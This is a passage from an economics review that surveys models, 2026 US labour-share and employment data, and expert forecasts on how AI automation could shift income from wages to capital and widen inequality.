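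Korinek and Suh also calculate what a government would do if it limited automation solely to make wages grow as fast as possible. In the baseline scenario, the government lets automation run freely for 14 years and then slows it down. The country loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up almost all the output it could have had. A government with a seven-year policy lag would have to start work on the limits in year 7, when wages were still rising and few voters had reason to ask for them.

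Whether wages collapse depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be. If there is, machines will eventually reach it. Korinek and Suh's argument for a limit is that the brain's computing capacity is finite. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages can rise forever. Society could also preserve enough work by reserving some jobs for people, and Korinek and Suh suggest priests, judges and lawmakers. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation between Patel, Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, discusses a similar possibility, the "relational sector", which is roughly the work that customers value because a person does it. Nobody knows how much of the economy that sector could support.

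The main simulations have a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so the collapse in wages makes nobody in them poorer. Most real workers own little capital, and their skills differ. In an extension with unequal skills, each worker's wage collapses when machines can do the hardest task that worker can do. Wages may collapse at one skill level after another while a shrinking group at the top earns more and more. In that case, the harm starts long before full automation and may not show up in average wages.

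### Scarce land, and machines that do research

The outlook is worse if the model includes a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh give this fixed resource 10% of income in their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years instead of rising forever, and labour stops being scarce after 25. As more machines share the same land, returns on investment fall until the capital stock stops growing. Automation continues, but economic growth fades. A government that was counting on abundance to pay for redistribution would then face falling wages without that abundance.

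The 10% may be too high. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive around 5% of world income, with few signs of a rise. A smaller share would delay the collapse, but in this model any fixed resource eventually causes it.

Automated research has the opposite effect. If machines can also do enough of the research, technology improves so quickly that wages rise without limit even after labour is no longer scarce, although the labour share still falls. In the simulation, output becomes infinite shortly after year 10. Korinek and Suh think both forces are plausible but leave it to others to model them together, so the wage forecast still depends on whether ideas or minerals run short first.

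### What a worker is worth when machines can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts with the economy at the end of the transition. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work is essential to growth and includes producing food and energy, advancing science and keeping order. Growth can continue without supplementary work, such as hospitality, literature, judging and perhaps academic economics. As computing power grows, the economy automates all bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work to people because computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

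Wages then depend on the cost of computing. If the computing needed to replace a plumber costs $40 an hour, the plumber earns $40 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would replace them. Output grows with computing power while wages stay the same, so the labour share approaches zero. Restrepo's model produces this result without explosive growth. Growth settles at a steady rate, even when machines do the science, unless computing power itself grows explosively.

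He estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all of today's computers together perform about 10^21, a figure that dates from 2023. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, those computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 people. Computing power would have to grow between 80,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match eight billion brains, at which point the labour share could be at most a half. If it doubled every year, that would take 16 to 23 years. Better software could replace people with far less computing than a brain uses, which would bring the date forward.

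Restrepo also proves that workers as a group never earn less than they did before AGI, because some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. A competitive market uses workers efficiently, so they must earn at least as much outside that zone as they would inside it.

This result differs from the collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations because the two models make different assumptions about how people work before AI. Restrepo's workers initially produce everything with their own labour, so they can move to a zone without AI and lose nothing. Korinek and Suh's workers use machines from the start. Once those machines can do anything, their rental price roughly triples in the baseline scenario, and a zone without AI would have to pay it. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with data centres for land or energy, though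 he expects AI to make such resources more plentiful. Nearly all real work needs tools, buildings and power, so his guarantee is weaker than it first looks.

The guarantee also covers only the total, so some workers' wages can still fall. If computing power is the limiting factor, firms automate gradually and most workers have time to move. If computing power is plentiful and better algorithms are the limiting factor, a breakthrough can automate a task suddenly. Wages for the people who did that task may then drop sharply, and certainly will drop if it was the last one on which they had an advantage. Other workers earn a large premium for a while because theirs is the task nobody has automated yet.

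### A wait of generations

Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, reach a gloomier conclusion about timing without assuming anything as powerful as AGI. Their model has two kinds of capital. Robots replace workers, while traditional capital, such as buildings and ordinary machinery, makes both workers and robots more productive. When robots improve, owners build more of them, and wages fall because people compete with a larger effective workforce. The larger workforce also makes traditional capital more profitable, so owners gradually build more of it, which eventually raises wages above their old level.

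In the long run, real income per person rises by 30% to 240%. Real wages also eventually rise in the main version, but Berg and colleagues warn that "eventually" can easily take generations. They try three other versions. In the first, robots can do only some tasks. In the second, robots replace only unskilled workers and help skilled ones, and the paper describes the transition under the heading "Distributional Carnage". The third adds a sector that robots can't enter. Automation increases both growth and inequality in every version.

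The results of these models depend heavily on who saves. Berg and colleagues assume that workers spend everything they earn, so the owners receive all the income from the new machines. They say this fits the evidence for the United States better than the usual assumption of one household that saves for everybody. If workers held even modest shares, some of the early gains would reach them while their wages were low. Berg and colleagues also describe earlier models by the economist Jeffrey Sachs and his co-authors in which wage earners do all the saving. The results there are worse still, because lower wages reduce saving and therefore investment, and each generation can end up poorer than the last.

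### The case that workers gain

A more hopeful argument relies on investors being patient. *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2022) cites a 2019 model by Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning as one in which the long-run supply of capital is perfectly elastic. Savers in such a model will fund any amount of machinery that earns their usual return, say 5%, and none that earns less.

Suppose a new machine lets a firm make $110 worth of goods for what $100 worth used to cost. At first, the owners may keep the whole $10. Their high profits attract investment, firms with more machines compete for the same workers, and the return drifts back to 5%. If competition leaves no other profits, the $10 must go to workers, because there is nobody else to receive it. In Korinek and Suh's model, if capital adjusts instantly, each advance in automation likewise raises wages until machines can do everything,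 and then wages collapse at once.

The argument can fail in several places. Capital takes time to build, and that delay is the whole problem in Berg and colleagues' simulations. A landlord or a monopolist may take the $10. Savers may want a higher return before they will hold much more capital. After full automation, the return never drifts back, because people who invest in new machines no longer need to compete for workers. Even if the argument holds, it is about average wages, so people whose particular skill has lost its value can still be worse off.

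Benjamin Jones argues in AI Frontiers that workers should hope for AI that is far better than they are, because of its effect on prices. Farming employed 80% to 90% of American workers in the eighteenth century and employs under 2% now, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. A pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, packaging, shops and other steps that still need a lot of labour, and spending shifted to these bottlenecks because machines made corn so cheap.

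An example with invented numbers shows why the machine's quality matters. Making one unit of a good takes an hour of work on each of two tasks. Two workers do one task each for $10 an hour, so a unit costs $20 and their combined pay for the hour buys exactly one. Then a machine takes over the first task. The table shows how many units the two workers can buy between them if the wage stays at $10.

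| | Machine costs $9 per unit | Machine costs 10 cents per unit |
|---|---|---|
| The displaced worker moves to the second task | 1.05 | 1.98 |
| The displaced worker finds no job | 0.53 | 0.99 |

With the very cheap machine, workers as a group lose almost nothing even if half of them are unemployed, though those without jobs still lose out unless those with jobs share their income. Workers gain almost nothing from the mediocre machine, even if they all find work. Jones expects AI to be cheap where it works at all, because electricity costs much less than wages. He considers rapid job loss a separate danger, since people may not be able to move to new jobs fast enough. He also accepts that workers would receive a vanishing share of income under full automation, but he doubts that this will happen soon.

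Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that the falling labour share can itself raise wages. As in Tabarrok's calculations, workers gain if output grows by proportionally more than their share of it shrinks. They prove that the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker, and estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve rich countries they study. For the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, goes with 2.4% higher average wages. They estimate that the declining share accounts for about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

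The estimates are more fragile than the theorem. The formula behind the 2.4% uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars. If we measure the same capital in thousands of dollars and change nothing else, the result has the opposite sign. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how productive the economy would be with the same capital and a different labour share, and here the choice of unit determines that assumption. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. They point out that if the labour share is falling because powerful firms are taking a larger share, wages fall too.

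Autor and Kausik's conclusion is still compatible with Korinek and Suh's, since wages in that model also rise in the earlier stages of automation, before they peak. It is risky to treat wage growth before the peak as evidence of what wages will do after it. Autor and Kausik themselves say that a falling labour share will raise inequality.

### From wages to fortunes

Moll and colleagues explain how automation can make the ownership of capital itself more unequal. Savers in their model aren't perfectly patient as a group, because fortunes don't last. Every year there is some chance that a family loses or spends all its wealth and has to start again. The economy must therefore offer a higher return to get people to hold more capital, and the extra return is

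return on wealth − savers' discount rate = p × γ × α

Here p is the yearly chance of losing the fortune, γ is how strongly people prefer steady spending over time, and α is the capital share after depreciation. If p is 4% and γ is 2, a rise in α from 20% to 30% lifts the extra return from 1.6 to 2.4 percentage points. The wealth gap between families that keep their fortunes and everyone else then widens faster. Some of the gains from automation also go to owners of capital through this higher return instead of to workers, so wages can stagnate or fall even in the long run. Neither effect would occur if the supply of capital were perfectly elastic.

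To test the idea, Moll and colleagues simulate the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. Their measure of inequality at the top rises from 0.54 to 0.65, about three quarters of the increase that Piketty and his co-authors estimated. This means the income needed to enter the top 0.1% rises from about 3.5 to about 4.5 times the income needed to enter the top 1%. They also estimate that the return to investors' wealth has risen by 0.5 to 2 percentage points since 1980.

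All this happened while the economy grew at about 2% a year, so this kind of inequality can rise without faster growth. The size of the effect is less certain. Moll and colleagues set the amount of automation so that it accounts for the fall in the labour share. If trade or market power caused part of that fall, automation had a smaller effect. The simplest version of their model also produces far too little inequality at the top, about 0.2 against 0.7 in the data, and they have to add risky investments to close the gap.

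### When capital no longer needs labour

In Moll and colleagues' model, inequality settles at a higher level. Trammell and Patel argue that after full automation it could keep growing. They start from the US Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held their wealth in the same index fund, full automation would raise the income figure to 0.75.

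Poorer households' wealth is largely in their homes, which can't be used to make robots or computers. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1%. The young companies that may gain most from AI are often private, so small investors can't buy their shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini could reach about 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

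It would stop there if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and avoided disasters. But the rich save and invest differently, as Piketty stressed, and faster growth makes these differences matter sooner. Suppose one family saves 90% of its capital income and another saves 60%. The ratio of the first fortune to the second doubles about every 48 years at a return of 5%, and about every 9 years at 30%.

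Several things that now limit inequality would also disappear. Young people could no longer catch up with their elders by working, and poor countries could no longer catch up with rich ones by making better use of underused workers. Once machines started the new companies, founders would no longer displace the established rich. Trammell and Patel do not say when this will happen, and their argument is more about the world after the transition than the transition itself.

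Albrecht concentrates on the years in between. He argues that rapid progress makes machines obsolete, which makes it harder for returns to stay high enough for labour's share to vanish. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3% for waiting, a new machine has to earn 33% a year before anyone will buy it. He thinks the capital share could instead rise to 60% or 70% and stop. That would leave wages for governments to tax and subsidise, though inequality would still be far higher than today.

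The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but rejects those premises. They assume that people will still control machines that outperform them at everything, that AI systems won't own property, and that courts will protect private fortunes of any size. The technology analyst Ben Thompson makes a similar objection in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it odd that such capable AI would remain under human control and today's property law, and he would expect ideas about property to change a good deal as abundance arrived.

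Not everyone agrees that this inequality would matter. Zvi reports the economist Tom Holden's view that people's consumption matters, not their wealth. Zvi would happily accept a world in which he was far richer and others owned galaxies, and he thinks a very small tax could support everyone. But he worries that wealth buys political power, and that the owners could then refuse to pay even that tax. If so, the early rise in inequality matters more than the level it eventually reaches.

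### Which comes first

In these models, harm tends to come before growth when investment is slow, workers own no capital, a fixed resource limits output, or the new machines are only slightly better than people. Harm and growth arrive together when machines quickly take over the last human tasks and can then multiply on their own.

| Model or argument | When inequality rises or workers lose, compared with faster growth |
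|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | Wages rise and the labour share slips a little; growth never speeds up |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI in 5 or 20 years | With it: wages collapse as growth takes off |
| Korinek and Suh, bout of automation | During the bout; wages recover from about year 9 |
| Korinek and Suh, fixed resource | Before: wages peak after about 10 years, and faster growth never comes |
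| Restrepo | With it: the labour share falls as computing power grows, though some groups may lose suddenly before then |
| Berg and colleagues | Before most of it: wages fall at once, while income takes much longer to reach its new level |
| Caselli and Manning | Average wages don't suffer in the long run, if capital is perfectly elastic and people are still needed |
| Benjamin Jones | Before, if AI is only slightly better than people; otherwise workers as a group gain |
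| Autor and Kausik | No date; inequality can rise while average wages rise too |
| Moll and colleagues | Before: inequality rises with growth at about 2% |
| Trammell and Patel | With full automation, and it goes on rising afterwards |

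## National accounts and job data: what has happened so far

In the models where workers lose first, the labour share falls while the economy grows at an ordinary pace, and the American figures for 2026 fit that description. Workers in private business outside farming received 52.8% of the value of its output in the second quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the September issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The December issue puts the third quarter at 52.7%, but the bureau revised the second-quarter data in between, so the two figures do not give the exact size of the fall. A comparison with a year earlier is safer. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the St Louis Fed's database, shows the share down 1.6% on the year, or roughly 0.9 of a percentage point, in the first estimate for the third quarter.

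Output in the same businesses grew by 2.6% over that year. Workers' total real pay grew by only about 0.9%, as hourly pay rose 0.7% faster than consumer prices and hours worked rose by 0.2%.

### Which labour share?

A second official measure, employees' compensation as a share of gross domestic income, is even lower. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that figure from Commerce Department data. That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which American workers received less than half of the country's income. The two official measures cover different parts of the economy and treat the self-employed differently, so they should not be combined into one series. A third series, by the economist Joel Prakken, adjusts the first measure for taxes.

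| Measure | Recent level | Labour income | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, nonfarm business | 52.7%, third quarter of 2026 | Employees' pay and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Output of private business outside farming |
| Compensation in gross domestic income | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 | Employees' pay and benefits only | Income of the whole economy |
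| Prakken's adjusted series | 61% in 2022, with no decline by the first quarter of 2026 | As in the first row | As in the first row, minus taxes on production and imports |

Gross domestic income is everything that people, companies and governments earn from producing the country's output. It includes self-employment income, none of which counts as compensation, and this is one reason compensation makes up less than half of the total. It also includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves, which involves hardly any labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes owner-occupied housing, government and non-profit organisations, leaving about 76% of GDP.

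The bureau does try to count the plumber's work. Nobody records how much of a self-employed person's income comes from labour, so it assumes that the self-employed earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. Suppose employees earn an average of $40 an hour. For each hour worked, a self-employed surgeon who makes $300 adds $40 to labour income and $260 to capital income, while a self-employed street vendor who makes $15 adds $40 to labour income and subtracts $25 from capital income. If more surgeons and fewer vendors work for themselves, the measured labour share falls even though nobody's work has changed.

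Company owners' income poses a similar problem. The owner of an accounting practice who does much of its work can often take their earnings as either salary or profit, and American tax law tends to favour profit. *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share* (Smith, Yagan and colleagues, 2022) attributed about a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017 to this relabelling of wages as profit.

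Depreciation matters more as companies buy more computers. Both official measures of the labour share divide workers' pay by gross output, part of which only replaces equipment that has worn out or become obsolete. In an economy with an output of $100, where workers earn $53 and replacing old equipment costs $15, workers get 53% of gross output but 62% of the $85 left to spend or save. If short-lived AI chips push replacement costs up to $18 and workers' pay falls to $51, the gross labour share drops by two points, while the net share stays at 62%. Workers lose $2, but that money goes towards replacing chips and does not make the owners richer.

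### Tariffs and prices

The bureau calculates labour's share by dividing workers' pay by output, which includes the tariffs and sales taxes companies pay, even though that money goes to neither workers nor owners. Suppose workers earn $60, owners earn $40 and the government collects $6 in these taxes. Labour's share of the $106 is 56.6%. If tariffs then raise tax revenue to $8, output rises to $108 and labour's share falls to 55.6%, although workers and owners still split the rest 60 to 40.

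Prakken's *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026) reports that labour's share of American income fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and has not declined since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. These figures exclude customs duties because they have surged. Prakken expects AI to lower the share eventually. He considers a falling share the surest sign that companies are adopting AI agents, because agents can replace certain workers almost perfectly and are quickly getting cheaper.

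The weak-links models suggest that a flat capital share is weak evidence that companies haven't adopted AI. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, seven decades of automation raised that share only a little. A flat share is better evidence that workers as a group had not yet lost income share to owners.

Prakken's series also stops in the first quarter of 2026, just before the sharpest fall. That fall was unusual because it came mostly from rapid price increases. The labour share equals labour cost per unit of output divided by the price of a unit of output, so it drops whenever prices rise faster than unit labour costs. In the second quarter, unit labour costs in the business sector rose at an annual rate of 1.2%, while prices rose at 7.4%. Over one quarter, that gap lowers the share by about 1.5%, from the 53.7% that the bureau had reported for the first quarter to 52.9%, almost exactly the published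 figure. If prices had risen at an annual rate of 3%, the share would have fallen by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Hours worked rose in that quarter and productivity grew slowly, which doesn't fit a wave of automation. Income still shifted to owners. At nonfinancial corporations, profit per unit of output rose 18.7% in the year to the third quarter, while labour cost per unit fell 0.8%. Tariffs can't explain this, because national accountants subtract them before calculating profits. For the whole economy, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows corporate profits growing by $384 billion in the second quarter and another $206 billion in the third. Wages may catch up with prices later, as they sometimes do after a burst of inflation, or companies may keep the wider margins.

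According to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech at Yale University on 12 November 2026 that changes in how statisticians assign income to labour and capital explain part of the fall in the labour share, but that a downward trend remains after adjustment. Prakken's finding of an eight-point drop before 2022 is also consistent with a long-run decline.

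### A decline that began before AI

Barr dates the start of the decline to 2001, after half a century in which the labour share stayed between 60% and 65%. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, gives 63.9% for the first quarter of 2000. The share has since fallen 11.2 points, to 52.7%, or a little over 0.4 points a year. Generative AI can't have caused the decline before 2022. Barr also said that the decline sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year. AI could have contributed to that acceleration, but the jump in prices and the tariffs came in the same period.

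He listed three explanations researchers have proposed for the long decline: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. These can occur together. AI might let a company replace some of its staff, threaten to replace the others if they ask for a rise, and outgrow competitors that can't afford the best models. But they call for different remedies. Competition policy might raise wages if dominant companies are holding them down, but it would do little for a translator whose work a machine now does for far less money.

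AI could also lower the labour share without automating any jobs. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that spending on data centres, which use enormous amounts of capital and employ very few people, is crowding out investment in housing and manufacturing that would have employed many more. He expects slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. If he is right, some of the damage should fade once the construction boom ends. Displacement by AI software would also show up as a falling labour share, but it would get worse as the software improved.

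Productivity figures should help separate these explanations, since companies that replace workers with cheaper machines ought to produce more per hour worked. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, but single quarters are erratic, and the bureau first estimated this one at 3.6%. Growth over the full year was 2.4%, against an average of 2.2% since 1947. In the wider business sector, productivity grew by 3.0% in 2024 but only 2.2% in 2025, even though AI was better and more companies were using it.

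Economists at Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, attribute much of the recent improvement in productivity to a recovery from the pandemic. Companies hired heavily around 2022, and output per hour slumped, then returned to a steady path that the economists call unspectacular. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle, but ChatGPT was released nearly three years into that period. AI may be contributing by now, but the aggregate figures can be explained without it.

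Evidence from Europe links AI to the labour share more directly. *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) compares regions that produced different amounts of AI innovation from 2000 onwards. Each doubling of a region's AI innovation was associated with a labour share 0.5% to 1.6% lower, or about 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points at the average share of 52%. High- and medium-skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower wages, while low-skilled workers gained some jobs.

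Comparing regions removes shocks that hit all of Europe at once, which the American national series can't do. But a region that invents AI doesn't necessarily use it, and most of the inventions were much narrower than today's language models. If the next ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, had the same effect as earlier ones, they would lower a 52% labour share by 2.5 to 8 percentage points, a serious but gradual decline.

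### Young workers in exposed jobs

Jobs data can show losses that cancel out in the national accounts. Barr has described these data in much the same way all year. In February 2026, in *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*, he said the labour market had slowed through the previous summer and was stabilising. Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) summarises the speech's three scenarios, which ranged from mass job disruption to a complete stall in the use of AI. By July, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, he saw little evidence of job losses across the economy but some evidence that AI had made it harder for young people to enter certain occupations.

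For the first half of that judgement, he cited a survey of corporate executives by Baslandze and colleagues and a Fed staff note by Liu and Webber on vacancies advertised by AI-adopting companies. For the second, he relied on Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people already use AI for, but they did find signs that companies had slowed their hiring of young people into those jobs.

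The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025), which used monthly data on millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll processor. It tracked employment by age group across occupations ranked by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do. In the first version of the study, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, and pay had changed little.

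That 13% is relative, so it could describe a group whose employment fell from 100 to 87 while other groups stayed at 100, or one whose employment stayed the same while the others grew by 15%. To exclude company-wide troubles, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company in the same month, so a hiring freeze that affected everyone there would cancel out. This can't remove a shock that hits exposed occupations in every company. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies had just hired far too many people, which would also have hurt young programmers first. The result held when they left out technology companies, so over-hiring in that industry is unlikely to fully explain it.

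Other studies find much less. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, a Yale Budget Lab report by Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025), compared how fast the mix of American occupations was changing with the pace after computers and the internet arrived. Nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the mix was changing only slightly faster than in those periods, and the change had begun before the release. Because the report covers all workers, a steep loss among a few hundred thousand young people would hardly affect its result, so it and the ADP result can both be right.

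*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark and linked their answers to state records of what each person earns. It found that using chatbots had no effect on workers' earnings or hours. The first version of the study ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Companies in Denmark can dismiss people fairly easily, so rigid employment law probably doesn't explain why the effect was so small.

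The Danish data end in 2024 and the first ADP results in mid-2025, when most people still used AI as a chatbot that helped with single steps. AI agents can now carry out whole software projects, so the null results are good evidence about the first two years of chatbots but poor evidence about 2026. The present picture rests mainly on Barr's more recent judgement. In November he still saw "relatively little displacement" and even some new jobs, Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports, but also signs that AI was replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. He was returning to the scenarios from earlier in the year (*Speech by Governor Barr on artificial intelligence and inequality*, 2026). On the same day the Fed published a staff paper on the current evidence, Nichols's *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026).

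Barr stressed that he was urging the country to prepare for "serious short-term disruptions", not predicting large job losses. He thinks much depends on whether competition turns AI into a cheap commodity or a few companies keep most of the returns. He also thinks AI could reduce inequality among workers. In one experiment he cited in July, professionals who used AI finished writing tasks 40% faster and with 18% higher quality, and the weakest writers improved most. A narrower gap in performance might narrow the gap in pay. But it might also lead employers to decide they need fewer writers, an effect that an experiment with assigned tasks can't measure.

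### Layoffs and unemployment

Companies increasingly cite AI as a reason for job cuts. US employers blamed it for 121,401, or about a fifth, of the 617,189 cuts they announced in the first ten months of 2026, according to *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026). They had blamed it for 54,836 in all of 2025. The monthly figures are erratic, though, averaging over 13,000 from January to September and then falling to 1,265 in October, the lowest of the year.

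AI's ability to replace workers is unlikely to have fallen by nine tenths in a month. These numbers depend on what employers chose to announce and how they explained it. A chief executive who hired too many people may prefer to blame AI, since investors like to hear that a company is using it. Others may avoid mentioning AI because it angers their staff. The count also leaves out jobs that companies never fill, and the payroll study found the damage there. Even taken at face value, 121,401 is less than 0.1% of American jobs.

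The unemployment rate is not alarming either. It was 4.0% in November 2026, HRD America reported, although hiring had stalled. But the rate can barely change even when many young people lose work. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two million young people would normally work in the most exposed occupations and 13% of those jobs disappear. If all 260,000 people affected looked for work and found none, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.15 percentage points in a labour force of some 170 million, which is within the survey's usual monthly margin of error. In practice, many would take worse jobs or go back to university, so the rate would rise even less. This is a drawback of bills in Congress that would use unemployment to trigger help.

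### Who owns the other half

How much a falling labour share raises inequality depends on who receives the rest of national income. In October 2026 the Fed published the 2025 results of its Survey of Consumer Finances, a detailed survey of what American households own and owe. According to EconoTimes's report on Barr's speech, the wealthiest tenth of households own nearly three quarters of the country's wealth, and the poorer half own about 2%. The top 1% own about a third, worth nearly $60 trillion, and the top 0.1% own a sixth. The threshold for the top 1% is $16.3 million, 76 times the median household's wealth.

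If capital income followed wealth exactly, the top tenth would receive nearly $75 of every $100 that moved from wages to capital, and the poorer half about $2. The real split is probably more unequal, because households between the middle and the top tenth have much of their wealth in their homes, which pay no dividends, and hold only 17% of publicly traded shares by value. In a separate Fed survey of household finances, 31% of respondents couldn't have covered a $500 emergency with cash in 2025, and losing a job would affect those households long before they received any dividends.

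Wealth has become more concentrated at the very top since the previous survey. Barr estimates that the 400 richest Americans own about 4% of the country's wealth, up from 3% in 2022. He calls this a rough calculation because it combines the survey with a list from *Forbes* magazine. He also cites research that attributes much of the growth in wealth inequality over several decades to returns on business ownership. This trend, like the fall in the labour share, therefore began before AI.

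Wealth shares from different datasets can't be compared directly either. In July, Barr put the top tenth's share of wealth at 59%, using the Fed's quarterly Distributional Financial Accounts. November's figure was nearly three quarters because it came from a different source, not because wealth had become more concentrated in four months.

Wealth can respond to AI much sooner than wages do. A share price reflects the profits investors expect for many years ahead, so the owners of AI companies become richer as soon as investors believe the technology will replace workers, even if it hasn't replaced any yet. A tax on wealth or a public stake in AI companies could therefore raise money before the labour share changes, though the amount would be uncertain because share prices can crash.

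### How soon would the data raise an alarm?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics releases its first estimate of the labour share reasonably fast, about five weeks after a quarter ends, but it is hard to know what a change means. The bureau first put the share for early 2026 at 54.1%, as Hiring Lab reported, and by June it had revised this to 53.7%. That 0.4-point revision is nearly half as large as the fall over the latest full year.

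If AI doubled the pace of the labour share's decline since 2000, the share would fall by an extra 0.4 points a year. After two years the extra loss would be 0.8 points, about as much as the share fell in the second quarter of 2026 alone, largely because prices jumped. A cautious statistician would want several more years of data before attributing the loss to AI. If the share instead fell by 1.5 points a year, as in the example where it goes from 60% to 45% in a decade, few people would doubt after two or three years that something had changed. They could still disagree about whether AI, tariffs or monopolies had caused it, and that disagreement could delay legislation for a long time.

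Waiting for a rapid fall in the labour share is risky, because in Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario it comes only when wages are about to collapse.

Payroll records give better warning of job losses in particular groups. They arrive monthly, cover millions of people and can show a loss among 22-year-old programmers that unemployment statistics miss. But the ADP study appeared almost three years after ChatGPT's release, and economists are still debating what caused the losses it found. The Survey of Consumer Finances is conducted every three years and published about a year later, so the next results will probably not appear until 2029.

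A policy can avoid some of this delay by responding to the loss whatever its cause. For example, a payment that grew automatically as the labour share fell would not require proof that AI was responsible. Its designers would still have to choose which labour share to use. A rise in tariffs could trigger payments under the bureau's headline series, while Prakken's version had shown no fall by early 2026. Averaging over three years would stop a single odd quarter from triggering the scheme but would also delay help when the fall was real.

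## Surveys: what economists, forecasters and the public expect

Statistics may take years to show how AI is affecting workers, so governments have to plan based on expectations. The most detailed ones come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

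### What economists expect from slow and rapid AI

Respondents first forecast the American economy taking everything into account, then again assuming that AI reaches one of three levels by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the five-day jobs. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but respondents could assume that companies would be slow to use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

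Their median forecasts were:

| | Starting point | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth (five-year average) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
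| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Even if robots can work anywhere by 2030, the median economist expects growth rates that the United States has seen before. The AI specialists expect faster growth, 5.3% a year by 2050 in the rapid scenario, but no group's median is close to 30%.

The labour share forecasts look cautious beside the recent data. If AI advances rapidly, economists expect the share to fall from 55.5% to 45% over 25 years. That is about 0.4 points a year, the same pace as the official measure since 2000. Their overall forecast is for the decline to slow to half that pace. They expected a drop of 1.2 points in the five years to 2030, but the official measure fell by about three quarters of that in the latest year alone, partly because prices jumped.

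Multiplying the growth and labour share forecasts together gives a rough idea of when workers would gain or lose. With rapid AI, workers' total earnings are about 0.4% lower in 2030 than in the overall forecast, but about 13% higher by 2050. Each median comes from a separate question, so possibly no individual economist holds this combination of views.

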